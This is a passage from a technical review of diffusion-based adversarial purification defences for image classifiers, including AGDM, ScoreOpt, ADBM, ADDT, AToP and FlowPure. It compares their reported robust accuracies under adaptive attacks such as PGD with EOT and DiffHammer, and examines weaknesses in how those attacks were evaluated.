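The first gradient steers the image towards a label y. The true label is unavailable at deployment, so y is presumably the guidance network's own prediction. The second gradient works like GDMP's but compares the network's class scores instead of pixels. If the perturbation barely changes those scores, keeping them close to the attacked image's scores should not restore the perturbation.

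To get such a network, Lin and colleagues minimise the following training loss:

L(f_φ(x), y) + λ · max D(f_φ(x), f_φ(x_adv))

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalises the largest change in class scores that an allowed perturbation can cause, with λ = 6. The training attack that searches for this perturbation only has to pass through this classifier, so it takes far less compute than an attack through the denoising steps.

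Lin and colleagues give these robust accuracies under PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Lee and Kim's gradual schedule | 55.82% | 56.88% |
| AGDM | 64.06% | 66.41% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 66.01% | 69.97% |

AGDM's clean accuracy is about 90.4% in both cases. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 45.90% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure, but lost almost three points of clean accuracy.

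AGDM's gain over DiffPure is large, and robust guidance is a plausible reason for it. Some of the robustness presumably comes directly from the adversarially trained network, so AGDM would partly be a combination of two known defences. Such combinations do not always help. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier trained with TRADES, whose loss has the same form as AGDM's. Its robust accuracy was 53.1% alone and about 50% on average with DiffPure in front of it. AGDM's 64.06% is well above both figures, so either guiding diffusion with a robust network works much better than putting DiffPure in front of one, or the attack on AGDM was too weak.

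The second possibility is worth testing, because AGDM's guidance creates the same easily missed gradient paths as GDMP's. Computing time is another reason for caution. Evaluating one attack on 512 images took about 13.8 hours on four A5000 graphics cards, or roughly 55 card-hours. By Lee and Kim's estimate, a full-gradient attack would take far longer, so the attack on AGDM probably used a heavily shortened denoising process. The published comparisons by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not include AGDM, and its scores come from its developers' own tests.

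### Raising the image's likelihood

A diffusion model's error in predicting noise indicates how typical an image is of its training data. A lower average error corresponds to a higher lower bound on the image's likelihood. Likelihood maximization, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, and ScoreOpt, published in 2024, use this relation for purification. In its simplest form, the method is gradient descent on the pixels, starting from x = x_adv:

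x ← x − η · ∇_x E‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, t ) ‖²

Here η is the step size, and the average E runs over noise levels t and noise draws ε.

A guided sampler moves through a fixed sequence of noise levels and returns a random image. The optimizer adds noise only to temporary copies, to compute the prediction error. The image never loses detail to noise, but the method also gives up DiffPure's main way of hiding the perturbation. The optimizer removes the perturbation only if doing so lowers the prediction error. Likelihood also ignores the label, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that leads the optimizer to a typical image of the wrong class.

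Adaptive attacks greatly lowered the accuracy of both methods. Li and colleagues ran the same full-gradient attack on ScoreOpt and DiffPure. ScoreOpt's accuracy fell from 91.41% on clean images to 13.28% under attack, while DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 42.2%. ScoreOpt also did much worse than DiffPure under ℓ1 attacks (10.94% versus 44.3%) and ℓ2 attacks (28.91% versus 60.8%).

One version of DiffPure adds Langevin dynamics, which also moves the image towards higher likelihood but injects fresh noise at each step. It scored 43.75% under the ℓ∞ attack, about the same as DiffPure given the spread between runs. Noise therefore seems to matter more for robustness than increasing likelihood does, though this version also includes DiffPure's own noising.

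Wang and colleagues tested likelihood maximization on WideResNet-70-16 with several attacks at 8/255. For DiffPure, their AutoAttack run included DiffAttack's extra loss.

| Attack | DiffPure, average | Likelihood maximization, average | Likelihood maximization, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.74% | 55.27% | 27.54% |
| AutoAttack | 57.60% | 32.56% | 17.97% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 17.99% | 9.38% |
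| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

Without an attack, likelihood maximization had an average accuracy of 87.77% and a worst-case accuracy of 74.61%. Plain PGD reduced accuracy almost as much as DiffHammer did, so this result does not depend on the disputed idea of weighting gradients by vulnerability. Any remaining gradient errors would most likely have made the defence look stronger than it is.

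On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the order of the attacks changed, and BPDA was stronger than PGD. At 4/255, likelihood maximization averaged 28.28% accuracy under BPDA and 55.31% under PGD. BPDA approximates the optimizer as the identity, so its success suggests that the optimizer changes these larger images very little. The weaker PGD result also shows that an evaluator who relies only on gradients through an optimizer can overestimate robustness.

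These tests used likelihood maximization to purify inputs for an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Li and colleagues did not test that defence because it requires thousands of times as much computation as DiffPure, so the low scores for likelihood maximization as a purifier do not show how robust the diffusion classifier is.

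## Training the purifier on adversarial examples

DiffPure's diffusion model learned to denoise clean photographs, but in use it receives attacked ones. After 100 forward steps, the noised image still contains about 95% of the perturbation. AGDM trained a separate guidance network, but other researchers have retrained the purifier itself to remove adversarial perturbations along with the noise.

### ADBM's path from attacked to clean image

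Li and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on noised adversarial images, with the clean image as the target. They call the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), where the "bridge" is the path between the noised adversarial image and the clean one.

Let x_0 be the clean image and ε_a the perturbation. Under ordinary noising, the perturbation returns to full strength as t falls to 0. ADBM's training path subtracts a growing share of it:

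x_t^d = √ᾱ_t (x_0 + ε_a) + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε − k_t ε_a

At the last forward step T, k_T = 0, and the path begins at the noised attacked image that the purifier will receive in use. At step 0, k_0 = 1, and the path ends at the clean image. In between, Li and colleagues choose k_t so that no denoising step needs to know ε_a. The purifier only ever sees the image and the perturbation added together, so it could not carry out a step whose formula contained ε_a on its own. Setting the ε_a terms in each step's mean to zero gives a recurrence, whose solution is

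k_t = √ᾱ_t − ᾱ_T(1−ᾱ_t) / ( √ᾱ_t(1−ᾱ_T) )

The perturbation's coefficient in the training input is then √ᾱ_t − k_t. With the linear noise schedule and T = 100, it fades as follows:

| Step t | Perturbation, ordinary noising | Perturbation, ADBM's path | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 75 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
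| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through denoising, the noise has fallen to about half its initial strength and the perturbation to about a quarter of its own, so the noise hides the perturbation better as denoising continues.

The training loss is

L_b = E‖ ε + c_t ε_a − ε_θ(x_t^d, t) ‖², with c_t = ᾱ_T√(1−ᾱ_t) / ( (1−ᾱ_T)√ᾱ_t )

This is the ordinary diffusion loss with one ε_a term added to the input and another to the target, which is why fine-tuning an existing model works. At step 100, c_t is about 2.95. Multiplying it by the noise's standard deviation of 0.32 gives 0.95, exactly the amount of perturbation in the input, so a network that predicted the target perfectly would remove both the noise and the perturbation.

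Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and each step draws T at random between 100 and 200. Afterwards the defence runs just like DiffPure, but with the new weights.

### Making the training perturbations

ADBM trains its purifier on perturbations meant to fool the classifier even after purification. To find them, Li and colleagues estimate the clean image from x_t^d with a single network call, pass the estimate to the classifier, and run three PGD steps to raise the classifier's loss. The classifier's weights stay frozen. They then use the resulting perturbation, ε_a, in L_b to update the purifier. They don't choose the perturbation by maximising L_b because that would only find images that the diffusion model denoises badly, which may not change the classifier's prediction.

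Both t and ε are random, so a training attack would normally have to average over many draws (EOT). Li and colleagues instead draw them once per training step and hold them fixed for both the attack and the weight update. This avoids the extra computation of EOT and gives the attack a fixed objective.

In the ablation, the full method averages 53.5% robust accuracy over three attack types, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. Leaving out any one of the classifier, the fixed step or the fixed noise reduces the average to 50.1% or 50.2%, which loses about three quarters of the gain. The published ablations don't vary the path. Training on the same perturbations without k_t would show how much the bridge itself contributes.

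### What ADBM gained

Li and colleagues used the same full-gradient attack as in their re-evaluation of DiffPure and ran it three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They tested the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 that ADBM was trained on and two bounds that it was not: an ℓ1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The adversarially trained network in the table, which was trained on about 50 million generated images, had the best ℓ∞ score. Its scores come from AutoAttack.

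| Defence (WideResNet-70-16) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2 ± 2.1% | 44.3 ± 1.3% | 60.8 ± 2.3% | 49.1 ± 1.7% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7 ± 2.2% | 49.6 ± 2.2% | 63.3 ± 1.9% | 53.5 ± 2.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |

The ℓ2 gain could be chance, since the deviations are near two points. The ℓ∞ gain is harder to dismiss as chance. ADBM also outperformed DiffPure on three other datasets, by an average of 5.2 points on SVHN (house numbers), 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.0 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

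The DiffPure in this table differs from the original in its sampler. To save computation, Li and colleagues ran both purifiers with five steps of DDIM, a deterministic sampler that can skip steps. Using the same sampler for both is the right way to isolate the effect of training, but DiffPure with its original 100 random steps scored 45.83% under the same attack, so ADBM's ℓ∞ lead over the defence as first published is only about two points. ADBM needs a twentieth of the network calls, and it still scores 45.7% with a single denoising step, which takes 0.06 seconds per image instead of 4.4. ADBM might also gain from random steps, but Li and colleagues did not report that combination.

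Compared with the adversarially trained network, ADBM is 23 points behind under ℓ∞ attacks and 34 points ahead under ℓ2 attacks. Its average across the three attacks is higher, but this partly reflects the choice of attacks, since the network was trained on only one of them.

Retraining the purifier makes little difference when the attacker cannot use gradients through the defence. Under four such attacks on CIFAR-10, three based on queries and one transferred from the undefended classifier, accuracy was 90.4% to 91.5% with ADBM and 90.2% to 90.9% with DiffPure.

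The fine-tuned purifier also works with classifiers it was not trained with. Li and colleagues used an ADBM trained with WideResNet-70-16 to protect the smaller WideResNet-28-10, where it scored 45.1% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 45.3% for an ADBM trained with that network and 42.4% for DiffPure. With a vision transformer, the transferred ADBM scored 28.9%, compared with 30.9% for direct training and 25.0% for DiffPure, so it kept about two thirds of the gain.

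### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues' first theorem says that if L_b is at most δ for an adversarial image, purifying it in one deterministic step leaves an expected squared distance to the clean image of at most

(1−ᾱ_T)T/ᾱ_T · δ

For T = 100 the factor is about 11.5. It contains T because L_b averages over all steps, and in the worst case all the error falls on the one step the sampler uses. A loss of zero would mean perfect purification, whereas Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure is always at least the size of the perturbation.

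The condition on δ is hard to meet. A network cannot recover every detail of an image from a noisy copy, so the loss never reaches zero. Training also makes the loss small only for perturbations like those that three PGD steps produce. An attacker chooses a perturbation after training and can look for one that makes the loss large.

The second theorem states that ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to turn an adversarial image into a clean one. It assumes infinitely many denoising steps and a reverse process that exactly matches the forward one, but the tested defence takes five steps with an imperfect network. The proof also compares two probabilities after dropping their normalising constants, which need not be equal, so the strict inequality does not quite follow as written. The theorems explain why the training target makes sense, but evidence for ADBM's robustness has to come from the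 attack experiments.

### Adversarial denoising training

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) arrived at a similar method from a different explanation of how purification works. They suspected that diffusion purifiers remove little of the perturbation and resist attacks mainly because their randomness misleads the attacker. To test this, they gave the attacker the exact noise values that the defence would use.

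A purifier with random denoising kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the noise added at the start, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. A purifier with deterministic denoising lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% robust accuracy in this setting.

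This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that deterministic denoising lowers DiffPure's score by less than five points, but the initial noise in their test was still random and unknown to the attacker. Liu and colleagues let the attacker fit the perturbation to one particular run, which is realistic only if the random seed leaks. Their experiment shows how much the defence depends on unpredictable noise, but it reveals little about how well the defence works against an attacker who cannot predict that noise.

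Adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) alternates two steps. The first refines a perturbation over five iterations to raise a frozen classifier's loss on the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image, made in a single call, much as in ADBM. The second trains the diffusion model to recover the clean image from an input that contains both ordinary noise and the perturbation.

ADDT also reshapes the perturbation to look like Gaussian noise. It draws as many Gaussian values as the perturbation has entries, sorts both sets, and replaces the largest entry with the largest Gaussian value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This keeps the spatial pattern of high and low values but makes their distribution Gaussian, like the noise the diffusion model is trained on. Training raised the model's FID, a measure of generated image quality where lower is better, from 3.2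 to 5.2 with this mapping and to 13.6 without it.

The reshaped perturbation replaces part of the ordinary noise:

x_t′ = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ( √(1−λ_t²) · ε + λ_t · ε_δ )

Here ε_δ is the reshaped perturbation. The weight λ_t is 0.03√ᾱ_t/√(1−ᾱ_t), capped at 0.3. On the linear schedule, this makes the adversarial part about 9% of the noise amplitude at step 100 and 17% at step 50. Its absolute size stays close to 0.03 down to about step 27, where the cap takes effect. ADBM's perturbation, by contrast, shrinks steadily along the path.

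Under 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76%. Two other diffusion purifiers gained about five points each. Under a lighter attack, neither fine-tuning on clean images nor using perturbations chosen by squared error instead of the classifier's loss brought any gain. Together with ADBM's ablation, these results are good evidence that the training helps because it uses the classifier's signal. They also suggest that a bridge is not essential, since ADDT gains at least as much without one, though the two teams used different tests.

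On full ImageNet the gain shrank to 0.52 percentage points, from 35.31% to 35.83%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training at this scale may need a larger model and more data.

There is some reason to doubt their attack on guided purifiers. Under it, GDMP scored 40.82% without guidance and 40.97% with squared-error guidance, whereas Lee and Kim had measured a 14-point loss from adding that guidance. Either the guidance was weak or the attack missed the gradient paths that guidance creates. Even so, the classifier-guided COUP scored only 50.78% in this comparison, five points below DiffPure, so its small lead under AutoAttack did not carry over to PGD with EOT. ADDT adds no guidance, so such a fault would not affect its comparison with DiffPure.

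### AToP and the cost of training through a purifier

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), takes the more direct route of training the purifier on the classifier's final output. (Its first author, Guang Lin, also led the work on AGDM.) The defence first damages the input with random transforms, such as Gaussian noise and missing patches, and a generative model then fills in the image. Training minimises

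L = L_org + λ · L_cls

where L_org is the generative model's original loss, L_cls is the frozen classifier's loss on purified adversarial images, and λ is 0.1. The adversarial images come from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack.

Lin and colleagues applied this to a GAN (a generator trained against a network that learns to detect its fakes) and to an autoencoder. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the GAN purifier's robust accuracy rose from 59.57% to 72.85%, and the autoencoder's from 44.73% to 59.18%. The GAN's 72.85% is two points above DiffPure's original 70.64%, but later attacks cut DiffPure's figure to the mid-forties, so this lead shows no real advantage over diffusion. Under PGD with EOT, which the AToP paper reports only for an ℓ2 budget of 1, training still raised the GAN's accuracy from 63.09% to 68.75% with the best transform, a much smaller gain.

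According to ADBM, the AToP paper found its method ineffective for diffusion models. AToP's limitations section gives a different reason, computing time. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning a diffusion model on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. ADBM and ADDT avoid most of this time because they estimate the clean image in one network call instead of running the whole denoising chain.

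### FlowPure and a retest of ADBM

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) went further in *FlowPure*, where one version of the defence adds no noise. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move samples from one distribution to another. For an adversarial image x_0 and its clean counterpart x_1, the network is given points on the straight line between them, (1−t)x_0 + t·x_1, and learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0. Purification follows the predicted direction in ten small steps.

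The purifier trained on PGD examples does well only against attackers who ignore it. On CIFAR-10 it scored 96.00% on clean images and 92.23% under purifier-blind PGD, but 1.17% under DiffHammer, which targets the purifier as well. It also generalised poorly, scoring 16.40% under a purifier-blind ℓ2 attack where DiffPure scored 89.25%. Its training examples came from attacks on the classifier alone, so they included no perturbations designed to withstand purification. The purifier also has no randomness, so an attacker can fit a perturbation to it exactly.

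A second version learns to turn Gaussian noise into images and never sees an adversarial example. It adds noise to the input, like DiffPure, and injects more during purification. This version did best under DiffHammer:

| Purifier (CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10) | Clean | Purifier-blind PGD | DiffHammer, average of ten runs | DiffHammer, worst of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
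| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 32.35% | 13.15% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, trained on noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |

ADBM scored eight points below DiffPure on average, even though it had led by more than five in its developers' tests. On CIFAR-100 it scored 7.13%, less than half of DiffPure's 15.87%.

The comparison favoured DiffPure, though, because it had a more robust sampler and faced a weaker attack. Collaert and colleagues ran ADBM with five deterministic steps, and the attack modelled exactly those steps. They ran DiffPure with ten random steps, but the attack modelled only five. Kassis and colleagues had criticised this kind of mismatch in DiffHammer's code because it weakens the attack.

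The retrained ADBM may also have reproduced the original poorly. Under purifier-blind PGD, which the mismatch cannot affect, ADBM lost 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 on CIFAR-100, while DiffPure lost 0.9 and 1.6. A purifier trained on PGD perturbations should handle them better than that. In Li and colleagues' own transfer test, where both purifiers used the same sampler, ADBM lost less than DiffPure.

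Still, a 13-point fall from the 45.3% that Li and colleagues measured on the same architecture is large, and DiffHammer may have exploited weaknesses that their PGD attack did not. Running DiffPure with the same five deterministic steps, and attacking the original ADBM weights, would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, ADBM's advantage is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from its developers' own evaluation.

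### Purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers

Nie and colleagues reported that combining DiffPure with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone, but they measured this with adjoint gradients. When Lee and Kim repeated the test with PGD and EOT, adding the purifier lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers. They used five denoising steps in both defence and attack so that the gradients matched. A classifier trained with TRADES fell from 55.32% robust accuracy alone to 54.02% behind a purifier with 100 forward steps, and to 51.52% with 200. A stronger classifier fell further, from 69.03% alone to 58.24% with 100 steps and 52.97% with 200.

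In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues tested three purifiers with two adversarially trained classifiers and four attacks. The table gives the lowest average score that any of the attacks achieved:

| Classifier | Alone | With DiffPure | With GDMP | With likelihood maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.0% | 51.75% | 58.26% | 56.48% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 49.27% | 51.57% | 53.10% |

No purifier improved on the classifier alone. Robustness appeared to improve under some individual attacks, such as PGD against AWP with likelihood maximization (69.37%), but other attacks on the same combination brought the score below 60%. The purifier also makes a deterministic classifier's output random, so an attacker with ten tries does even better. Worst-case robustness was 11.7 to 24.8 points lower than that of the classifier alone.

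A likely reason is that the purifier makes larger changes than the attacker does. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. DiffPure's noise is about five times that size, and denoising does not restore every detail. The classifier's input then contains purification errors that were absent from its training, along with whatever remains of the attack.

Lin and colleagues report the opposite for AToP, where an adversarially trained ResNet-18 improved robust accuracy but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. But their ablations used BPDA, which cannot resolve the disagreement. Neither Lee and Kim nor Wang and colleagues used adversarially trained purifiers, so a purifier and classifier trained together might still do better than either alone.
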